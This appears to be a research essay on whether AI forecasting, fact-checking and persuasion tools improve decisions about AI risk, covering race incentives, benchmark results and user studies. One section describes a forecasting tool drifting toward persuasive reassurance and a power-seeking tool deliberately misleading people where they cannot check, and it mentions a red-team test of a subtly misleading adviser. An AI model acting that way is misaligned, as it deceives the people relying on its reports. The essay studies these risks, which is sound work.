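The reply is that shared knowledge can change the incentives. In an invented example, two equally strong companies each choose whether to race or slow down. Winning the whole market is worth 100 to a company, sharing it 50, losing it 0, and a catastrophe −100. There is no risk of catastrophe if both slow down, and the risk is the same whether one or both race.

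| What the two companies do | Value to this company if the danger is 10% | Value if the danger is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 50 | 50 |
| This one races, the rival slows down | 80 | 20 |
| Both race | 35 | −10 |
| This one slows down, the rival races | −10 | −40 |

At 10%, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives each a better result whatever its rival does, so both race and get 35, although they would prefer the 50 each gets if both slow down. At 40%, a company should slow down if it expects its rival to, because 50 is better than 20, but it should still race if it expects its rival to race. This is an assurance game, in which the outcome depends on what each company believes about the other.

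The switch between the two games happens when the danger is 25%. If a catastrophe counts as −1,000, which seems closer to how most people would value the end of humanity, it happens at about 4.5%. Leaders who mean what they say about the danger may therefore already be in an assurance game, where the obstacle is their lack of confidence in each other.

Some of them describe it roughly that way. In July, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down automated AI research. *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,386 signatories and stresses that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment on the statement that he had signed because it helps establish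 "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on.

Common knowledge then spread quickly. On 12 September Amodei published his first essay on slowing down. Within nine hours Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all publicly endorsed it or its direction (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk had conspicuously stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

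Behaviour has changed much less than language. At the end of September six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. Lifland's modelling suggests that 14-day waits throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless.

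China is the hardest part of the incentive problem. Amodei says that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. According to openparliament.ca, AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that company heads are desperate for something to defuse the race but generally don't believe that anything can. That belief could be wrong, but better forecasts would not necessarily make anyone more hopeful. A leader who trusted the very low forecasts that Alexander got for a US–China treaty might race harder.

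Error and incentives are also hard to separate, because incentives produce errors. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and therefore probably an agreement with China. If Lifland is right, Amodei, one of the best-informed people in the industry, is making the kind of error Finnveden describes. Mowshowitz says that Amodei "has to take this position", since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front of the race. Finnveden says that political and self-serving forces distort people's beliefs today, and that these forces won't go away by themselves.

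The incentives view is therefore stronger on the broad question, because telling the heads of AI companies that AI is dangerous will achieve very little. Finnveden's view is more convincing on narrower questions, such as how much a given delay would help, what rivals would do in response, and whether anyone could verify a deal. For the company in the example, a private forecast might be much less useful than one that its rivals and the government receive at the same time. Finnveden similarly says it could be essential for several key players to get powerful tools at about the same time, so that they can check each other. But sharing the January forecast would be awkward because it depends on test results that the company wants to keep secret.

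### When the tool itself misleads

If the estimates are wrong and every later link in the chain holds, the tool not only wastes money but makes things worse, because leaders will confidently act on a mistake. In Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden describe two ways this could happen.

One danger is epistemic misalignment, in which a powerful tool steers people's beliefs away from the truth and nobody notices. Suppose a company trains its forecasting tool on the ratings that managers give its reports. Managers like clear arguments and dislike delays, so the tool gradually gets better at writing persuasive reassurance. This is Goodhart's law: when people push hard on a measure, it stops tracking what they wanted it to measure. More computing power worsens the problem by making the reassurance more persuasive. Using a second AI to judge the reports only helps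 if its errors shrink with each round of training instead of building up.

This can happen even if the tool has no goals of its own. If the tool is also misaligned in the usual sense and seeks power, it could deliberately mislead people wherever they can't check its answers. The January forecast is a worrying case because the company would probably build the forecaster from its own latest model, and would then be asking that model about its successor.

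The danger varies by type of tool. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden worry least about ordinary forecasts, which people can score, and most about conceptual research, where people are poor judges of whether an idea is right or merely satisfying. Forecasts about the distant future are also risky, because people learn the answer too late to correct the tool. In an earlier essay, Finnveden proposed a test in which one team makes an AI adviser as subtly misleading as it can and researchers see whether the people it advises notice. If those people end up with terrible forecasts, we should assume that a scheming AI could fool them too.

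The other failure is trust lock-in, where a mediocre early product keeps its place because people trust tools that many others have adopted. It may also recommend itself and talk down its competitors, especially if its owner profits from that. Someone with a political agenda could exploit the same process by launching an apparently neutral fact-checker. The influence at stake is considerable. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) observes that language models already select much of the information people receive and often replace search engines.

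Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden think automation makes lock-in more urgent for fact-checkers. Building a good fact-checker currently takes editorial judgement, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. When AI does most of the building, computing power will matter more, and irresponsible organisations can buy that just as easily.

They still advise getting tools into use early, arguing that some product will have the advantage of being first and that it would be bad if the people who worry about lock-in were the ones who held back. That argument is a little too convenient, since every builder believes that their own tool deserves trust. It is more convincing alongside their other proposal, which is to let outsiders audit how a system reached its answers. They suggest that groups with good motives but little money could focus on publishing evaluations of other people's tools, which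 could cost less than building rival ones.

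## Do AI reasoning tools make people's beliefs more accurate?

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. It is much less clear that using AI makes people more accurate, and in some experiments people who used it became less accurate.

### How accurate AI forecasts are

Researchers usually judge forecasts by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over all questions. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

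In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for the best AI model on the ForecastBench benchmark and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). That is roughly the gap between a well-calibrated forecaster who is always 89% sure and one who is always 91% sure.

By July 2026 several systems had caught up with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent evidence, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. On questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events, it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. On questions generated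 from databases, such as economic statistics, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters in early results.

"Parity" here means that the researchers could not detect a difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* notes that the superforecasters, who made their forecasts in 2024, shared no questions with the newest models. So the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty and extrapolate, which gets less reliable every month. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

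Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes other objections to the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the result, but some of its points are good. The superforecasters of 2024 worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally work in teams, which do better. Some of the supposedly harder questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, depend mainly on looking up data. The AI systems may also be copying market prices. An earlier model, GPT-4.5, was given these prices for some questions, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them.

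Copying is the most serious of these objections for epistemic AI, because most policy questions have no market to copy from. But AI forecasts seem to contain some information that market prices don't. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that did worse than busy prediction markets, yet combining its forecasts with the market prices gave better predictions than the prices alone, which would not have happened if the system had merely copied them.

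The Metaculus contest avoids the problem of old human forecasts, because its professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. In the second quarter of 2025, the team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by 20 points per question. Metaculus reports that in spring 2026 the bot team trailed by 1.25 points over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. By summer the gap was 0.26 points, as mentioned earlier.

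Nine of the ten professionals each beat every individual bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. Wilson also found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points in the summer, so an organisation that chooses its forecasting system carelessly could get much worse advice than it would expect from the headline results.

In 2025, de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. De Neufville now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026), but also works with the forecasting company Preseen.

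### Forecasting with an AI's help

An accurate forecaster helps people only if they use it well. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a November 2023 experiment in which 991 people predicted six numbers about five weeks ahead, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December. Some could consult a version of GPT-4 instructed to reason like a superforecaster. A control group had a much weaker model instructed not to forecast. People with the GPT-4 assistant had 24% less error than the control group.

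A third group also had GPT-4, but the researchers had told it to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things happen. When the researchers asked this assistant directly about the refugees and migrants, its answer was almost six times too high. The people who used it still had 28% less error than the control group, about the same improvement as with the good assistant.

A question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network explains part of this odd result. With that question excluded, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the bad one by 29%. So good advice was probably better than bad, but even bad advice came with a large improvement. People weren't simply copying the assistant's numbers. The bad assistant's estimate of global flights was 46% too high, yet its users had the smallest errors of any group on that question. Perhaps the conversation made them think harder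 or gave them useful background. The trial can't show whether either happened, and because everyone had some kind of AI, it doesn't compare people with AI to people without it.

A small pilot study does make that comparison. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), students and other adults from Berkeley forecast questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They worked in teams of three, but each person entered a separate forecast. Ming then grouped the people who had AI by how they had used it. The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always answering 50% would score 25.

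| Forecaster | People | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| The four AI models alone, on average | – | 5.5 |
| Polymarket's prices | – | 3.5 |

Overall, the people with AI had an average error of about 13.6, hardly better than the 14.7 of those without it. The same models working alone had less than half the error of either group. People who used the AI to check a guess did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Ming thinks they used it to reinforce what they already believed. Those who did best were unusually curious, humble about their own opinions and good at taking other people's perspectives.

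The groups of nine are tiny, and because Ming sorted people into groups afterwards, the differences may come from the people rather than from how they used the AI. Teammates also influence one another, so the 77 forecasters provide less evidence than 77 independent ones would. The result is still worrying for the January forecast in the previous section, because a company's leaders would come to it with a start date already in mind, much like the people who fared worst.

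As a possible remedy, Ming had another 30 people use a model that asked questions instead of giving answers. Of these, 30% reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 21% of those using the ordinary models. Those 30% remained accurate, but people who would have copied an answer did no better than people without AI. Nearly everyone disliked the tool, rating it 1 or 2 out of 10, so a commercial developer would have little reason to sell one like it. That gives philanthropists a better case for funding one.

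### Fact-checks

Most people would come across a fact-checker more often than a forecasting tool. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, 2024) showed about 2,000 Americans a mix of true and false political headlines, and gave some of them ChatGPT's verdicts as well. ChatGPT correctly labelled 90% of the false headlines as false, but its verdicts did not make readers significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks written by people did.

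ChatGPT's fact-checks made readers' beliefs less accurate in two cases. Readers believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure about them. The experiment used an early version of ChatGPT, and newer models mislabel fewer true headlines as false. The harm from unsure verdicts may be harder to eliminate, because an honest fact-checker will always be unsure about some claims.

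Current models differ greatly in how often they guess when they don't know an answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guessed instead of declining to answer, among the questions it didn't answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

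These figures show how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. Suppose two models each know the answers to 80 questions out of 100. If the first guesses on 59% of the other 20, about 12 of its answers are wrong, or 13% of those it gives. If the second guesses on 4% of them, about one is wrong, or 1%. A fact-checking tool should use the second kind of model. The tool's builders would then have to find a way to express doubt that doesn't make readers more gullible, and they could test different wordings quickly and cheaply.

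In the social network X's Community Notes system, users write short corrections to misleading posts, and X shows a correction only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since 2025, AI systems have also been able to write notes. In *Supernotes*, De, Bakker and colleagues (2024) had AI combine several people's notes on the same post into one. In a test on 100 posts, participants preferred the AI's version to the best existing note about 75% of the time.

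That is good evidence that AI can write corrections people like, but not that those corrections make readers' beliefs more accurate. DeVerna and colleagues found that a mostly accurate checker may not improve beliefs. The human raters give Community Notes some protection, but they can only catch errors they recognise.

### Persuasion

The most encouraging result on factual belief comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later. The AI did not reduce belief in conspiracies that had really happened. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of its claims and found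 that 99% were true and none were false.

The researchers in that experiment had the AI argue for the truth, but AI can also persuade people of conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that people were unsure about. Arguing for the theory raised belief about as much as arguing against it lowered belief. Telling the AI to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies, so this fairly simple safeguard may help if developers choose to use it.

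*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion, found that developers may make their models less accurate without meaning to. In the study, 19 models tried to change the political opinions of 76,977 people in the UK. Another AI, which the researchers had compared with professional fact-checkers, then checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and judged 81% of them accurate.

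In a study of AI persuasion, models persuaded people most effectively by giving them lots of information. Models told to focus on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible, but they were also less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under those instructions and 78% under others. In the most persuasive set-ups, the AI made about 22 factual claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with study-wide averages of about six claims and 16%.

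The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. The trade-off more likely arises because a model told to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones, so it may be avoidable. Training models to imitate earlier successful conversations made their claims about five percentage points more accurate and left their persuasiveness roughly unchanged.

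Most of these conversations were about policies, so the researchers couldn't measure whether people's opinions became more correct. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month, so someone who had heard several false claims could still hold the resulting opinion after forgetting where it came from.

AI can be more persuasive than even expert human debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each and could win cash prizes. AI still changed people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

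The debaters did as well as the AI when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. Normally its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Much of the AI's advantage therefore came from how much it wrote, which has nothing to do with being right. In a company deciding whether to release a model, someone who uses AI to argue for the release could out-argue a colleague who has a better case but doesn't use AI.

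### Where nobody can check the answer

In a comment on a 2026 Forethought essay about whether AI will improve or damage people's reasoning, Wei Dai objects to optimism about epistemic AI, arguing that ground truth is scarce. Dai says that AI is advancing rapidly in mathematics and coding, where developers can train it on feedback that is quick and easy to get, but helps little in philosophy, long-term strategy and even economics, where they can't. According to Dai, it is still impossible to give an AI a paper from an unfamiliar field and get a trustworthy verdict on its conclusions, and AI has improved at this very slowly, if at all.

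In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI's effects on society, also see a widening gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to measure part of this. People can often agree on whether a particular objection to utilitarianism is good, even though they may never agree on whether utilitarianism is true. The researchers collected 951 objections to 442 positions in subjects including ethics, politics, decision theory and AI safety. They rated each objection by hand for qualities such as how central a point it attacks and how successfully, and gave it an overall score between 0 and 1. They then asked AI models to rate the same objections.

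One position in the dataset is a joke argument meant to derive a moral duty from plain facts. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The moral claim is hidden in the second premise, because accepting that all her beliefs are true means accepting her moral views. One objection wrongly places the moral claim in the first premise, which only reports what she believes. The human raters gave this objection between 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and praised its insight.

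To compare models, the researchers looked at pairs of objections to the same position. A model received no penalty if it put the two in the same order as the main human rater. If it reversed them, the penalty was the difference between that rater's two scores, so it was largest when a model ranked a terrible objection above a brilliant one.

| Judge | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.173 |
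| GPT-4, January 2024 version | 0.152 |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 0.099 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 0.080 |

GPT-4's penalty was only 12% lower than the penalty for random guessing, while GPT-5's was 54% lower. That is a lot of progress in 19 months, and it counts against Dai's impression that AI has hardly improved at this kind of reasoning. But the same paper also supports Dai's explanation, since letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference and sometimes made its performance worse. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train extended reasoning mainly on maths and code, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy.

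Neither result is conclusive. The score measures agreement with one person, Emery Cooper, who rated almost all the objections. Strong objections in the dataset are often long and in the researchers' own style, while AI-written ones tend to be weak, so a model could do well partly by recognising the style. The newest models in the test are also more than a year old. Ranking other people's objections is also easier than finding a consideration everyone has missed, which is what a leader would most want from a strategic adviser.

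More data of this kind might be cheap to collect. In its list of neglected projects, Forethought estimates that developers would need dozens of times as many ratings to usefully train models on them. The dataset has 1,458 ratings, and a short one takes 5 to 15 minutes. At ten minutes each, thirty times as many would take about 7,300 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work, and would cost under $1 million even at $100 an hour. Finding enough people whose judgement is worth copying would be harder. Forethought suggests graduate students in fields such as philosophy.

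### What carries over to decisions about AI

The forecasting results apply best to near-term questions with clear answers. One spring question on Metaculus was whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. A system that does well on such questions should also help estimate whether a bill will pass or when a rival will release its next model. An AI company or government could act on those forecasts today, and would probably do better to adopt them unchanged than to use them to check its own guesses.

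The January forecast is conditional because it depends on whether the company delays. Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year ago. The experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump.

Even a perfect conditional forecast could mislead a company that is deciding whether to delay a training run. Suppose companies tend to postpone training when their safety tests look alarming. Accidents might then be more common after delayed runs than after runs that start on time, even if delay always makes a run safer. A forecaster asked only how likely an accident is after a delay would correctly give a high probability, and the company might wrongly conclude that it should go ahead. The company needs to know how delay would change the risk of an accident given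 the same test results.

AI may eventually be better than people at this kind of forecasting because it can work through far more combinations of factors. With ten yes-or-no factors, such as whether the tests looked alarming and whether a rival was close behind, there are 1,024 cases to forecast. That is too many to reasonably ask of a human team, but an AI system would need only a little more computing power. Alexander says that at least one company already does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI on a strategy game, *Freeciv*, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. The game is much simpler than the real world, but it should at least show whether AI can tell a cause from a coincidence.

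Forecasters also do unusually badly on AI progress. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year, although some experts doubt that AI is a special case. If he is right, a tool with an excellent general record could still lead a company to think it has more time than it does. The company could assume that progress will be faster than forecast, but it wouldn't know by how much.

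The experiments on users are harder to apply to AI company leaders because they involved students, members of the public and paid online participants, who had no great stake in the answers. The head of an AI company has expert staff who can spend days checking a report, and so might be harder to fool with a flood of doubtful claims. But that person may also badly want a particular answer, which could worsen the habit of using AI to confirm a guess. An AI company could test this fairly cheaply by giving some of its managers a forecasting tool for a few months, withholding it from others, and scoring both groups on questions that affect their work.

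## Should the tools be aimed at key decision-makers or at the public?

A team with a good forecasting tool could aim it at key decision-makers, the few people whose choices most affect AI risk. These are mainly senior officials and the leaders of companies that build the most advanced AI models. The team could instead aim the tool at the public, or use it to score what public figures say so that they have more reason to be accurate.

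| Strategy | Example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Serve key decision-makers | Private forecasts for an AI company's leaders | A few people's choices matter most, and better information would change them |
| Serve the public | A free fact-checker or forecasting site | People will use it, their beliefs will improve, and politicians will respond |
| Change public figures' incentives | A published record of each executive's predictions and promises | An audience will notice a bad record and hold it against them |

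Finnveden favours showing the tools early to frontier AI companies and governments. He expects them to have the best models when AI can do almost any job, so they could improve the tools faster than anyone else. Their decisions are also the ones he most wants to be well informed. He can imagine a company working continuously to make its AI good at forecasting and strategy, or using it almost entirely for technical research. An early demonstration might push a company towards the first approach, even if the next models made the tool obsolete. Finnveden would probably wait until the tools have improved before showing them to governments, because he expects more friction there, though he holds that view weakly.

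MacAskill and Moorhouse expect more from the third strategy. In Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* (2026), they argue that the most promising tools will do more good by changing incentives than by helping individual users. People have less reason to publish a misleading claim if they know that software will check every claim and display the results.

Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* (2026) leaves open whether a good future depends more on raising the floor, by improving everyone's reasoning, or on raising the ceiling, by improving the clearest thinking. Raising the ceiling isn't quite the same as serving key decision-makers, since the clearest thinkers may have no power. If a tool helps a researcher notice a new danger, the warning still has to reach somebody who can act on it.

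### Do officials act on better information?

Some of the best evidence comes from two experiments in Brazilian local government, reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021). In the first, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. The researchers then offered them the result of a trial from another country. On average, the officials were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to see a result. Those who saw one moved their estimate roughly a third of the way towards it on average, though about a quarter of them didn't change their estimate at all. The officials showed little sign of confirmation bias, which means giving more weight to evidence that supports what one already thinks.

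The second experiment measured what mayors did. At a convention for 1,818 recently elected mayors, the researchers invited 881, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about trials in which letters reminding people to pay their taxes had worked. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited telephoned the towns. In the control group, 32% of towns used such letters. Attending the session raised the chance that a town used them by about 10 percentage points.

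Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so about four more towns adopted the policy for every 100 invitations. That is a lot for 45 minutes of a mayor's time, but the researchers had deliberately picked an easy policy. Reminder letters are cheap, bring in money and cause little controversy, whereas delaying a new model is expensive and may help a company's rivals. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that recommending the letters without any evidence might have worked as well.

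Routine mattered far more than evidence in whether US cities adopted changes they had tested. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, which tests small changes to the way governments communicate. One trial compared two versions of a letter about unpaid traffic fines. City staff had helped design the new versions and tested them on their own residents, but the cities kept using them after only 27% of the trials. They adopted 30% of the versions that had clearly worked and 25% of those that had seemed to make things worse.

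The best predictor of adoption was whether the city already sent something similar. When a trial changed an existing letter or email, the city adopted the new version in 14 of 21 cases (67%). When a trial introduced a new message, the city kept it in 6 of 52 cases (12%). Academics and specialists had predicted a gap of 11 percentage points, but the actual gap was 55. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to inertia. The city already has staff and a schedule for an existing letter, so someone only has to change the wording.

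The cities got about a third of the improvement they could have had by adopting every version that worked. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would help most, a key answer was for their leaders to make adoption a priority, while stronger evidence ranked near the bottom.

If AI companies are anything like this, a separate forecasting dashboard could go unused however accurate it is. A forecast is more likely to be used if it is part of something the company already does, such as a safety review before each release. A builder might therefore do more good by persuading one manager to add a question to an existing form than by making the forecasts slightly more accurate. The comparison is limited because the head of a company gives much more attention to a big release than a mayor gives to the wording of a letter about fines. For decisions that large, inertia probably matters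 less and conflicting interests matter more.

Officials can misinterpret evidence even when they read it. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, asked 400 policymakers, aid staff and researchers how much certain programmes would raise school enrolment, then showed them invented results that varied at random. Participants changed their estimates more when the results were better than they had expected than when they were worse. They also paid too little attention to how uncertain each result was. Compared with someone who started from the same beliefs and updated them correctly, they could end up expecting an effect almost 10% too large, and the range they were 95% sure contained the true effect would be 31% too narrow.

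Policymakers were more confident than researchers from the start, although they knew less about the programmes. They made up only about a fifth of the participants, and Hjort and colleagues found no similar bias towards good news, so the bias may not be universal. It would matter a great deal in an AI company, where anyone who wants to release a model would welcome a low estimate of the danger.

Vivalt and Coville also found an easy partial remedy. In a follow-up, people took uncertainty more seriously when they saw how many people a study had included than when they saw the equivalent statistical range. A forecasting tool could similarly show an executive how many comparable questions it has answered and how often it was right.

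### Forecasting inside governments

US intelligence agencies have tried something close to aiming the tools at key decision-makers. For ten years from 2010, they ran a prediction market on their classified network, where staff bet points on world events. About 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) gives one insider's estimate that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited the market.

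The agencies also paid for a forecasting competition, which the Good Judgment Project won by finding superforecasters and giving their predictions extra weight. Its forecasts were more accurate than the market's. None of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to use its forecasts in a finished report.

Twenty-five national security professionals were interviewed about how to make such programmes last. Bureaucratic politics came up as an obstacle in 60% of the interviews. For example, analysts who have built careers on their expertise may not want a crowd's forecast to count for more than theirs. Lack of interest in probabilities came up in 56%, and ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were in 48%. The market also never had a permanent owner. The National Intelligence Council took it on, then handed it back to the research agency that had helped launch it, whose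 job was to develop new methods rather than run them. Funding for the market ran out in 2020.

Only 8% of the interviewees blamed difficulty of use or a lack of transparency, which AI forecasts should reduce because they arrive in minutes and come with reasons. AI doesn't obviously address the more common complaints, and analysts may resent a machine's forecasts even more than a crowd's. However, the sample is small, and the researchers found most of the interviewees through earlier forecasting projects or academic contacts.

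The agencies may also have had some reason for caution. In *Too soon to tell*, Mandel argues that readers should be somewhat skeptical that the market beat traditional analysis. Mandel has also criticised traditional analysis and recommended that the agencies look at ways of combining and correcting forecasts, so this skepticism doesn't come from a defender of the old methods.

In *Collaborative Intelligence*, the Federation of American Scientists urges the US government to resume crowd forecasting, starting with a pilot at an outside research centre. It notes that the earlier tournaments asked many questions in quick succession to measure how accurate crowds are. This works well for that purpose, but it doesn't ensure that anybody needs the answers.

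Some European projects start from what officials want to know. In *Foreign powers are using prediction markets*, Ingber interviewed Adam Siegel, whose company wrote software for the US market. On the Swedish site Glimt, according to Siegel, members of the public forecast questions from Ukrainian officials, and some of Ukraine's intelligence analysis uses the results. In Germany, the think tank Bertelsmann Stiftung holds workshops with government bodies, then turns the warning signs they identify into forecasting questions. Britain's government platform, Cosmic Bazaar, has closed, although its work may resume at a think tank. Siegel has a commercial interest in forecasting, and the use of forecasts in an analysis doesn't show that they changed a decision.

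Governments have also had the opposite problem with AI, trusting an answer too readily. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe an incident during that spring's war with Iran. A report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response. The report was false, and AI had been involved in producing it. Nobody had to persuade officers to adopt a new tool, because they already used intelligence reports routinely. Putting a forecast into an existing process makes people more likely to use it, even if the forecast is bad.

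Buyers may also struggle to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. Federal News Network's *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* (2026) covers an investigation by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, into whether a company misled commands about its ability to predict world events. Buyers can protect themselves by having several companies forecast the same events a few months ahead and waiting for the scores before signing a contract.

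### Does the public need convincing?

Americans are already worried about AI. In an AP-NORC survey, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said it was developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

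A tool that only persuaded Americans that AI might be dangerous would therefore tell most of them what they already think. The polls are also some evidence against Alfour's claim that most of the public has never heard of the risk of extinction. They aren't decisive, because a question about human survival introduces the idea to anyone who hadn't thought of it, and people can answer "somewhat concerned" without effort. Such answers don't show whether people would change their vote over AI, or would rather hear about prices and healthcare.

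If voters are worried, why haven't politicians done more? Voters may care more about other things, in which case better information about AI will make little difference. Companies and fear of China may outweigh public opinion. Or voters may want action but not know which laws would help or how their own representatives voted. A reasoning tool is most useful in the last case, and we can't tell from the polls how common it is. Researchers could find out fairly cheaply by showing a random group of voters their representatives' records on AI and seeing how many contact those representatives or change their vote.

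Anyone who funds an honest tool has to accept that it may calm people down, because someone who learns more about AI might become less worried about one danger and more worried about another. A campaigner who only wants to make people more worried should fund advocacy instead.

Reaching the public may not require a new product. AP-NORC found that 21% of adults had used AI, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the November midterms. Many of them presumably use the big companies' chatbots, which a small charity can't replace. But it could publish truthfulness scores for those chatbots, as Finnveden suggests, and so improve what millions of people read without needing users of its own.

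### Scoring public figures

MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposed reliability tracker would apply the same idea to people. Software would collect a public figure's past statements and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would compare them with what happened and combine the results into a rating. MacAskill and Moorhouse would start with the predictions of well-known pundits. They suggest that financial firms might pay for ratings of companies' statements, which would make the project less dependent on donors.

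A tracker like this could be useful in AI safety because companies make promises that outsiders can check. Anthropic's promised 14-day waits are an example, provided outsiders can find out the dates. A journalist or legislator could quickly see which companies had kept their promises. A few thousand such readers might be enough to embarrass a company, so the tracker wouldn't need a mass audience.

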